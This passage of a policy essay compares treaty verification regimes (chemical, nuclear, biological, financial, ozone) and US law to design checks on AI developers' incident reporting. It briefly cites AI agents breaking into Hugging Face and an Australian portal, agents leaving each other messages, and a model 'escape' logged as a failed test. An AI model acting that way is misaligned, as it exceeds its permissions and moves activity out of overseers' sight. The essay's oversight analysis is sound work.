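The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for checking private companies. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Most chemicals used in these weapons also have peaceful uses, so each government collects figures from its industry and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, with lower thresholds for the more dangerous ones.

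| Chemicals | Example | A plant must declare above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams for research or medicine, any amount for defence | Any declared plant |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne, or less for a few very toxic chemicals | Ten times the declaration threshold |
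| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Unlike the compute thresholds in AI laws, the Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds don't go out of date, because a tonne of phosgene is as dangerous now as it was when the convention took effect in 1997.

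Governments must send the previous year's figures by 31 March. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that declared activities for 2024. Of these, 69 (77%) met the deadline and 21 were late. Kuwait filed one day short of a year late. Eleven more states sent a "nil" declaration, stating that they had nothing to declare.

An AI treaty should adopt the nil declaration. Every three months, each developer would either list its reportable incidents or state that it had none, and a named executive would sign the filing. To hide an incident, Calder would then have to make a false statement rather than just stay silent, and many legal systems punish false statements more severely than missed deadlines.

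Under the chemical regime, the OPCW also compares the figures that exporting and importing governments each declare for shipments of listed chemicals. Many mismatches come from differences in how countries keep customs records, but each one gives the OPCW a specific question to ask.

By the end of August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). It planned 241 inspections a year before the pandemic, but only 200 a year for 2024 and 2025.

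Most plants get two to five days' notice. Inspectors tour the site, compare production records with the declaration, and look for signs that the plant is making a Schedule 1 chemical. No country has to accept more than twenty inspections a year of its Schedule 3 and other ordinary plants, so many plants in countries with large chemical industries go years without a visit. AI inspectors could visit all twenty or so frontier developers every year.

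Companies accept these visits partly because the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Its officials describe the rules for handling that information as stringent in OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). The Commission settles disputes over leaks, and an OPCW employee who leaks a company's secrets can lose immunity from prosecution. AI companies have more reason to worry about inspections, because an inspector can remember most of a page about a new training method but can't take away a chemical reactor.

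### What Syria hid

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified their destruction. But inspectors' samples showed traces of chemicals that Syria had not declared, and its explanations kept changing. The OPCW never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete. In 2025 it said it had "no doubt" that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead it (OPCW (2025)).

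The penalties had little effect. In April 2021, member states suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. By then, investigators had found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined. The OPCW sent monthly reports to the Security Council (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026), but in 2017 Russia and China had vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks.

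Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor let the inspectors in. In the year after March 2025, they visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and collected over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). UNN's *Syria has begun destroying the remnants of Assad-era chemical arsenal* reports that they found a significant quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in May 2026. The new government added a production facility, two storage sites and munitions to the declaration in June and regained its rights on 9 July (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The OPCW's director-general confirmed this in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's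 *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The inspectors correctly maintained for a decade that the declaration was false, but they could not find most of what was missing until they had a cooperative government. AI auditors could similarly show that Calder's report doesn't match its logs and still need Norland to compel Calder's staff to explain the difference.

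### The inspection nobody has requested

The convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating. Any party can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another party's territory, and the other party can't refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council (31 of its 41 members) vote to stop it. No state has ever requested one, even though several governments have publicly accused others of keeping chemical weapons.

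The likely reasons are political. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the violation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused gets a clean record, perhaps undeservedly. The accused can also request an inspection in return. Governments have preferred to ask the OPCW for special missions, including to Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) says these tools date from a different political environment. It also reports that 51 parties have not named the airports or border crossings where inspectors could enter, although the convention requires them to.

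The OPCW's staff have no power to start an investigation themselves, as the director-general reminded governments in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). An AI treaty should give its secretariat that power, at least for a first request for documents, so that no government has to make the accusation.

Whether a requested inspection goes ahead by default also matters. MIRI's draft treaty, published by If Anyone Builds It, requires a majority of a 15-member council to approve each challenge inspection. Governments that wanted to avoid offending the United States or China could therefore stop an inspection by abstaining, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule they would have to vote openly against it.

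Speed would also matter more for AI. A state facing a challenge inspection can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Chemical traces usually last that long, but Calder could delete its logs in an afternoon. A treaty could require the developer and its cloud provider to preserve all relevant records from the moment a request arrives, and treat any deletion as a breach in itself.

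### Nuclear safeguards before and after 1997

For its first decades, the nuclear inspection system mainly checked governments' own reports. A state without nuclear weapons declared all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors counted the material, sealed containers and installed cameras. They aimed to notice in time if roughly enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, went missing.

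After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it at a research centre they had visited regularly. They had checked the declared material, but most of the programme used other equipment in other buildings. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

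The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. In addition to their nuclear material, these states must declare their research plans and places that hold no nuclear material, such as workshops that make parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site, and can swab surfaces for particles. The older safeguards agreement lets the IAEA confirm that declared material is still in peaceful use, while the protocol also lets it look for signs of anything undeclared. However, a state may decline to join the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2006 and again in 2021.

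An AI treaty that checked only the models a developer chose to declare would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. To avoid this, a treaty would need to require declarations of data centres, large chip purchases and internal use of unreleased models, so that inspectors could compare a developer's account of its models with its equipment.

When the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the state to the Security Council. The board has done this for six countries.

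| Country | Reported | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the breach; Iraq was already under sanctions |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; a new government had disclosed the old one's breach |
| North Korea | 1993 | Called on it to comply; sanctions came only after its 2006 nuclear test |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its programme |
| Iran | 2006 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
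| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |

Only Iran's referral led to new sanctions, which came more than four years after an exile group exposed the country's enrichment plant at Natanz. None of the six countries referred had a veto on the Security Council. An AI agency that reported the United States or China, which both have one, could expect even less action, so a treaty shouldn't rely on referral as its main penalty.

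### Biological weapons and voluntary returns

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has almost 190 parties and a support unit with a handful of staff, but no inspectors. Since 1987 the parties have agreed to exchange annual returns on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checks the returns and a state breaks no law by failing to send one. About a third of the parties sent one in the mid-2000s, and the share passed half only in the early 2020s. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created inspections, arguing that it would endanger trade secrets without catching cheats.

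The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Western governments learned most about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected in 1989.

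States can complain to the Security Council about a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia did so in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation, three permanent members voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia and the United States had not agreed on inspectors in advance, so the Council had only their competing claims.

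Voluntary health reporting has a similar weakness. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that governments can manipulate the annual self-assessments of outbreak readiness they send WHO, and recommends combining self-reports with independent review. The biological convention's return rates suggest that many governments would not submit voluntary AI reports, and Sverdlovsk suggests that some of the most important reports would be missing or false.

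### Grey lists and trade bans

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards on money laundering, has no court, and its recommendations are not a treaty. Officials from other countries visit a state and grade both its laws and how well they work. A state that scores badly gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't, the task force can put it on the grey list and publish the reforms it expects. A separate blacklist, which calls for countermeasures, contains only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

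Banks do most of the enforcing, by scrutinising payments to a listed country more closely or by no longer handling them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The size of this effect is uncertain, because listed countries usually have other problems that also drive investors away. An earlier study of payment data by Matthew Collin and colleagues found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that listed governments criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted governments.

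Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022. In 2020 its parliament passed more than a dozen related laws, and a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, of financing terrorism. The pressure has also done harm, because banks have cut off charities and migrants' families rather than check them one by one. The task force has never listed the United States, even though its reviewers gave the country the lowest grade in 2016 for transparency about who owns companies.

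That exception is a serious problem for a grey list on AI. A public list of states with overdue reports would probably embarrass a middle-sized country into acting. But the list would most need to influence the United States and China, and investors won't leave either country because an AI agency criticises its reporting.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer relied on trade restrictions rather than reputation. It banned parties from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with states outside the protocol, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from those states. A state outside the protocol could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same standards. The bans removed most of the advantage of staying out, and South Korea, a major exporter of such products, joined in 1992 partly for that reason. Every UN member is now a party. *Lessons for COP30* reports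 that countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, although cheap substitutes and aid to poorer countries also contributed a lot.

Missing data could also lead to penalties under the protocol. Poorer countries had extra time to phase out the chemicals, but one that didn't report its starting consumption could lose that time. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other parties restricted its exports and offered money to close its factories. Russia stopped production in 2000.

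The protocol also shows how outside measurement can expose a false report. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Air samples taken in South Korea and Japan placed much of the increase in eastern China, where campaigners found foam factories using the gas. China cracked down and emissions fell. No instrument abroad could detect a dangerous test result at Calder in this way.

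### What research on treaties found about enforcement

Individual cases can't settle whether penalties make treaties work, because anyone can pick only the successes. The largest systematic attempt to answer the question is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). According to Hoffman's account, published by Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. It then pooled 199 estimates from the 82 better studies.

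Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For the other fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security), they compared four design features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines or expulsion, was linked to better results. They conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. They also warn that a treaty without penalties can do harm, because a repressive government can sign it to win approval and then carry on as before.

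In its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team had said in advance that it would compare treaties by enforcement mechanism. That makes it less likely that the researchers tried many comparisons and reported the one that showed an effect. But the finding is weaker than the review's title suggests, for several reasons.

The studies cover only 53 treaties, out of more than 250,000. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted every result into a Z-score, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A large study of a small effect can have a higher Z-score than a small study of a large one, so the pooled figures are a poor measure of how much good a treaty does. Oversight may have helped even where the data can't distinguish its effect from zero.

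Selection is a deeper problem, because governments choose which treaties to join. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that states which accepted an IMF rule on currency payments mostly complied because they would have done so anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them once they have joined. They found that selection explained little of the difference between von Stein's results and Simmons's earlier ones.

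The same problem affects the finding on enforcement. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. They may also insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would make penalties look less effective. Some treaties also address harder problems than others. Replacing a refrigerant, for example, is much easier than giving up coal. Mitchell argues in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that nobody can compare treaties fairly without allowing for this difference.

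The review also found larger effects when studies measured them from signature, much smaller ones from ratification and none from entry into force. This could mean that governments change their behaviour more in response to negotiations than to legal obligations, or that they sign when they have already decided to change.

On balance, the review supports putting penalties in an AI treaty, but it is a poor reason to spend less on inspectors, because nobody can fine a developer for hiding an incident that no one has discovered.

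### Five ways to check an AI developer

Inspectors, employees and victims each see a different part of what happens at an AI company.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Incidents and test results that staff recorded but the company did not report | Events nobody recorded, and deleted logs |
| Records of computing use | Undeclared training runs, or a model still running after the company said it had stopped | What a model did, and most tests |
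| Whistleblowers | A decision to hide or relabel an incident | Dangers that staff did not recognise |
| Government test institutes | Abilities that a developer left out of its report | Past incidents, and models the institute can't use |
| Victims | Real intrusions, with dates and technical traces | Unnoticed harm, near misses and test results |

An audit is the closest equivalent to a chemical inspection. Suppose Calder's staff wrote 500 internal incident records last year, and five of them describe events it should have reported. An auditor who reads 50 records at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. Reading 200 raises the chance to about 92%. Auditors could also have an AI model read all 500, preferably one that Calder didn't make. They should include failed tests in the search, since an engineer may have filed an escape as a failed test. If Calder chooses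 and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to search less thoroughly, so the national authority should choose the auditor and bill Calder.

Records of computing use are much better at revealing secret training than secret incidents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do. A verifier checks parts of the register, for example by rerunning some of the declared work, then assesses whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run.

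Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and the verifier can account for 97% of them, leaving about 6.5 million unexplained. A modern chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice might average 40% of that, or 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The unexplained time could therefore hide a run of about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ would take almost a third of the data centre's time, which would be very hard to hide. But a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen might need only 1,000 chip-hours, or 0.0005% of the total, and a compute register would not show the result.

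A register showing which model was running on which chips could still have helped after the Hugging Face break-in, because it might have exposed the leftover version of the main model before OpenAI found it on 29 July.

Collecting the records is feasible because the chip supply chain involves so few companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies worldwide, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He suggests that large data centres send auditors anonymised usage reports, with occasional inspections to confirm them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, but that most of the more sophisticated methods need years of research. Developers could also spread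 a secret training run over many small sites.

Protected whistleblowers can reveal intent, which records can't. Only someone who was in the room can tell an inspector that Calder's managers discussed an escape and agreed to call it a test. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, and Pasechnik's defection supports this view. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of large penalties, and AI regulators could do the same, since an employee who reports a developer may be giving up shares worth millions.

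Whistleblowing would have done little in May 2026, however. The OpenAI team that noticed agents leaving each other messages had no misconduct to expose, because nobody was hiding anything. The company was confused, and auditors are better than whistleblowers at finding confusion.

Government test institutes can repeat a developer's tests and compare the results. If Norland's institute finds that Calder's model can break into a power grid, and Calder's last report didn't mention this, Calder either missed the ability or concealed it. The institute must also confirm that it has the right model, because Calder could supply a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that could prove the tested model is the one the company uses, without revealing its weights, but they doubt that current chips could resist a determined state. Institutes also can't test a model they don't know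 about, so they depend on declarations of unreleased models.

Victims provide the best evidence that an incident occurred, and a treaty could make much better use of that evidence. Under such a treaty, when Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, the national authority could have sent the intruder's technical traces to all frontier developers and required each to say within 48 hours whether the agents were theirs. OpenAI would have had to search its records by 18 July, two days before it made the connection. The procedure would cost little because there are only about twenty companies to ask, and a false denial would be easy to punish once the truth came out. However, it works only if the victim notices something, and Australia did not.

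### Penalties that could reach the companies and their governments

To deter silence, the expected fine has to exceed what the company saves by keeping quiet. If reporting an incident would cost Calder €50 million in lost sales and repairs, and the chance of discovery is 40%, the fine must be more than €125 million (50 ÷ 0.4). If the chance is 5%, the fine must exceed €1 billion. Better inspection therefore allows smaller fines, which parliaments are more likely to approve and courts more likely to uphold. Keeping the cost of honest reporting down also helps, because a regulator that fines companies for the incidents they report will soon receive fewer reports.

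Penalties against governments are harder to design. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade agreements work partly through reciprocity, because a country that breaks its promises can lose the benefits it gets from others. The United States and China could punish each other this way by withholding warnings, but both would be less safe. Sudland has no frontier developer, so it has no warnings to withhold.

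Belfield proposes barring states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips. This would give most countries a strong incentive to set one up, and it resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban in penalising countries that stay outside. But the United States, which designs most of the chips, would be unlikely to cut off its own companies, and China, already under American export controls, would see the rule as another way to hold it back.

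Sudland and its neighbours do have customers. A treaty could let its parties suspend sales of a developer's models when an independent panel finds that the developer has hidden a serious incident, or that its government has blocked the report. The suspension would end when the missing information arrived. One small country's suspension would have little effect on Calder, but the EU, India, Japan and Brazil acting together could cost it a large share of its revenue, even if Norland had a veto in the Security Council. Companies would then have their own reason to press their governments to send reports on time, just as exporters had a reason to want their governments to join the Montreal Protocol. The main danger is that governments would use the power to protect their own AI industries, so the panel should have to publish its evidence, with security details removed, before any suspension starts.

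## Turning the duty into national law

An inspector can open a developer's records, and a court can fine the developer, only if national law allows it. Turning an international duty into national law is especially hard in the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers. An American president can back a Security Council resolution or sign a treaty and still have no legal power to make OpenAI report risk information.

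### Why an international promise may not bind an American company

Some treaty provisions are "self-executing", meaning American judges can apply them as soon as the country ratifies the treaty. Most promises to regulate companies are not self-executing, so they bind the United States towards other countries but impose no duty on companies until Congress passes a law.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that 51 Mexicans were entitled to a review of their American convictions because officials had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. José Medellín, on death row in Texas, relied on the ruling and the president's instruction. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international obligation but held that neither the ruling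 nor the instruction was enforceable law. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's judgments, and the justices read this as a promise of future action by Congress and the president. The president alone could not turn that promise into law, and Texas executed Medellín a few months later.

An earlier case, *Charles Coles Diggs, Jr., et al., Appellants, v. Elliot L. Richardson* (1976), concerned a 1971 Security Council resolution that called on states to avoid dealings with South Africa that might entrench its rule over Namibia. American officials later visited South Africa to discuss importing Namibian seal furs, and a group of citizens and Namibians sued. The State Department had written that approving the imports would breach the United States' obligations, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the plaintiffs. It reasoned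 that the resolution was addressed to governments, gave individuals no rights, and used a diplomatic standard that judges could not easily apply.

The D.C. Circuit left open whether a differently worded resolution could be self-executing. A drafter could try to write one that addresses duties directly to developers and sets exact thresholds and deadlines, but it would probably fail. UN members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, which sounds much like the promise in Medellín's case. Stephen Mulligan, a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, also writes in *International Law and Agreements* (2023) that lower courts don't let a treaty create crimes or spend money by itself, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. An AI reporting duty would need penalties and funding for officials to read the reports.

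Congress can also override an obligation by passing a later law. The Council ordered an embargo on Rhodesia in 1966, and five years later Congress passed a law that allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome again. The same appeals court refused to stop the imports in *Diggs v. Shultz*, because the later statute overrode whatever duty had existed. Congress did not restore the ban until 1977.

### Routes through Washington

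| Route | Who must agree | Could it make developers report? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | Usually only after Congress also passes a statute |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of each house | Yes, if the approving law contains the duty |
| President's own agreement | The president | Only if an existing statute already gives the power |
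| Ordinary statute | A majority of each house and the president | Yes |
| Order under the UN Participation Act | The Security Council, then the president | In part, and no court has tested it |

A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators take part. An ordinary statute usually needs 60 Senate votes, because a minority can otherwise prolong debate, and it must also pass the House. A reporting treaty would need both the Senate's consent and a statute to carry it out.

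US presidents usually avoid treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements are executive agreements, which don't need that vote. The North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, took effect after majority votes in both houses of Congress. No court has settled which subjects require a treaty, so a president who sought majority approval from both houses for an AI agreement would face some criticism but have good precedents.

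A president acting alone can do much less. Some scholars argue that the president can make an agreement without specific approval if existing law allows what the agreement promises and Congress has not objected. The Obama administration defended an agreement on counterfeit goods partly on this ground. Critics answer that every agreement needs a basis in the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. For AI, this theory would help only after Congress had passed a federal reporting law.

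The simplest course would be a single statute that requires developers to report and authorises the president to exchange the reports with governments that meet set conditions. The CLOUD Act of 2018 did something similar for electronic evidence in criminal cases, and the United States has since made agreements under it with Britain and Australia.

The statute would have to be precise. U.S. prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention after she spread toxic chemicals on the doorknob of her husband's lover. That law copies the treaty's definitions almost word for word. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant it to cover a local assault. Courts could read an AI law just as narrowly if it simply copied a treaty's definition of an incident.

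Presidents can act faster under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial readiness. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on the largest training runs, and gave companies 90 days to file the first ones. But a president can revoke such a rule just as quickly, as President Trump did. If a foreign government had come to depend on those reports, it would have had no recourse.

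### Stretching the UN Participation Act

Congress passed the UN Participation Act in 1945 so that presidents could carry out Security Council sanctions without asking for a new law each time. Its key provision is codified in the U.S. Code as *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*. When the Council has decided on measures under Article 41 of the Charter, the president may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their people, or involving property under American jurisdiction. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $1 million, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

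A president can act quickly under the Act. The Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, and President Clinton's order implementing it took effect nine days later. But presidents have used the Act for embargoes, and using it to impose a domestic reporting rule would be new.

The wording covers some events more clearly than others. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, it was communicating with a foreign country, and a power to "investigate" such communications plausibly includes demanding a report. If a customer in Sudland used an American model to design a pathogen, there would be an economic relation to investigate. If the developer found the same ability in an internal test of an unreleased model, there would be no such communication or economic relation. The phrase about property under American jurisdiction, which government lawyers could cite,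 covers economic relations and communications that involve such property. A company testing its own model on its own computers is engaged in neither.

The president might be able to get around this by forbidding foreign sales by any developer that had not filed its reports, including those on internal tests, since nearly every frontier developer sells abroad. The Act allows the president to regulate foreign dealings "in part", to the extent necessary to apply the Council's measures. A court might accept this argument, but recent case law weighs against it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a similar emergency law, which lets presidents "regulate" imports, does not let them impose tariffs. The Court may likewise find that the power to "regulate" foreign dealings does not include the power to impose a testing regime.

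The Act could therefore probably support a reporting rule for incidents that cross a border, which would be a useful stopgap while Congress worked on a statute. But it is a poor basis for requiring reports on dangerous test results.

### What developers could argue in court

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people or companies speak. Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California show how this could threaten a reporting law. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies tell the state how they define and handle content such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a duty to assess, and report to officials, whether an online service might expose children to harmful content. California said these reports were confidential, but the court found that the First Amendment still applied.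 Calder's risk reports would look similar, because they would also be a company's assessment of its own product, written for officials.

The best reply is in the *NetChoice* ruling itself, where the court said that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be acceptable. It objected to making companies report on speech the state disfavoured. An older Supreme Court rule also lets governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial settings, if the burden is reasonable. The date of a break-in and the name of the model that carried it out should qualify. The first ruling on an AI law also favoured disclosure. xAI sued over a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in early 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the statute during the case.

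Calder's lawyers could still argue that a chatbot's instructions for making a poison are speech, so a duty to report on them is again about content. That argument is much weaker for an agent that breaks into a power company. A careful drafter would require developers to report events, test scores and safeguards, and leave officials to judge how dangerous the model is. Officials would then lack the developer's own opinion, which is often the most informed one available.

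The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, is a small obstacle to mandatory reports and a larger one to inspections. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks report large cash transactions. Four years later it held that safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in, although they need not suspect a particular violation. In 2015 it held that hotels must be able to contest police demands for their guest registers before a neutral official. The Court has exempted a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI is not among them.

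A law can meet this objection by providing for warrants. Before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Clinton (1997) announced an agreement to require warrants for any involuntary search of an American business. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) then created two kinds of warrant. For a routine inspection, the government mainly has to show that the site is subject to inspection and that the international body chose it by the agreed procedure. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, a judge must find probable cause that someone has broken the law.

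The second requirement would be a serious problem for AI. If Sudland's suspicion rested on intelligence it would not share, an American judge might well refuse the warrant. A statute could at least order the developer to preserve its logs while the judge decided.

The US government may have to compensate developers if it discloses their trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as property. Monsanto had given the government test data on its pesticides. It could claim compensation for disclosure of data it had submitted under a legal promise of secrecy, but not for data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An AI law should therefore state from the start which foreign governments and international bodies may see a report.

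That may not be enough, because Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, while a developer that has to report on an unreleased model gets nothing. The chemical weapons law offers a better answer, because it lets a company that loses a secret to an international inspector sue the United States for compensation. The company must give a year's notice before suing, during which officials seek redress through diplomacy. Once the company shows a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. An inspector whose leak costs the government money faces American sanctions for at least ten years.

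The BIS (2008), the Commerce Department bureau that accompanies the inspectors, said that American companies had reported no loss of confidential business information. This is encouraging, though a company may not know it has lost a secret. AI developers also have more to lose than chemical plants do from a glance at a document.

Self-incrimination is the weakest objection. American corporations have had no right to refuse evidence on this ground since 1906. Employees do have the right, but they can't use it to withhold the company's existing records. An engineer could refuse to write a new account that might lead to her own prosecution, and the company would then have to find someone else to write it. In 1971, the Supreme Court also upheld a law requiring drivers to stop and identify themselves after an accident, largely because the law served road safety and most accidents are not crimes.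 An AI incident law is similar, as long as it covers developers generally and does not single out suspected offenders.

### Trade, secrecy and privacy laws that pull the other way

Trade agreements are probably a smaller obstacle to disclosure laws than AI developers' opponents fear. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each country from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, from another member's companies as a condition of selling software there. The ban protects only foreign companies, so it would stop Canada from routinely demanding OpenAI's code but would not stop the American government. The agreement also lets a regulator obtain code for a specific investigation, provided the regulator keeps it confidential.

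An incident report need not contain source code. It is less clear whether model weights count as source code, because they are numbers that no programmer wrote and the agreement does not mention them. The agreement also makes an exception for measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security or for its duties to maintain international peace. Complying with a Security Council order would qualify on the second ground, and under the UN Charter the order would prevail over the agreement anyway. An AI treaty would not automatically take priority, so its text should state that it overrides conflicting trade promises between its parties.

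Export-control law is a more practical obstacle. In the United States, it can treat technical information as an export if a company sends it abroad or shows it to a foreigner inside the country. An AI company could therefore need a licence to let a Brazilian inspector read its logs in San Francisco. Since March 2022, the US rules on hacking tools have exempted certain technical information that people exchange to disclose a software vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. Congress could extend that exemption to AI reports.

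Nuclear secrets are harder to share because, under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. If a test showed that a model could correct the flaws in a bomb design, the transcript could be secret, and sending it to Sudland could be a crime. Sudland needs to know only that the model gives this kind of help, who can use it and what the developer is doing about it. The statute should name an official who can approve a warning with those facts within hours.

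Privacy law applies when a report includes users' conversations. European law generally recognises a foreign agency's demand for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, though companies sometimes have other grounds for a transfer. An American statute alone would not meet this condition, but an AI treaty could. However, the EU's highest court has rejected one agreement on passenger data as too intrusive, and a treaty that required sending whole conversations abroad would risk the same result. The safer default is to leave users' data out of reports unless an investigator asks for particular records and gives reasons.

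### Thirty-five months for the chemical declarations

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and joined it just before it took effect, after the Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval, according to Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), and made them binding on the president (U.S. Senate, 1997).

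No domestic rule yet required American companies to declare anything. The dates below come mainly from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. The date of the president's order comes from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Date | Step | Months since the convention took effect |
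|---|---|---|
| 29 April 1997 | The convention takes effect | 0 |
| July 1997 | First industry declarations due at the international body | 3 |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress's implementing law | 18 |
| 25 June 1999 | President's order assigning the work to departments | 26 |
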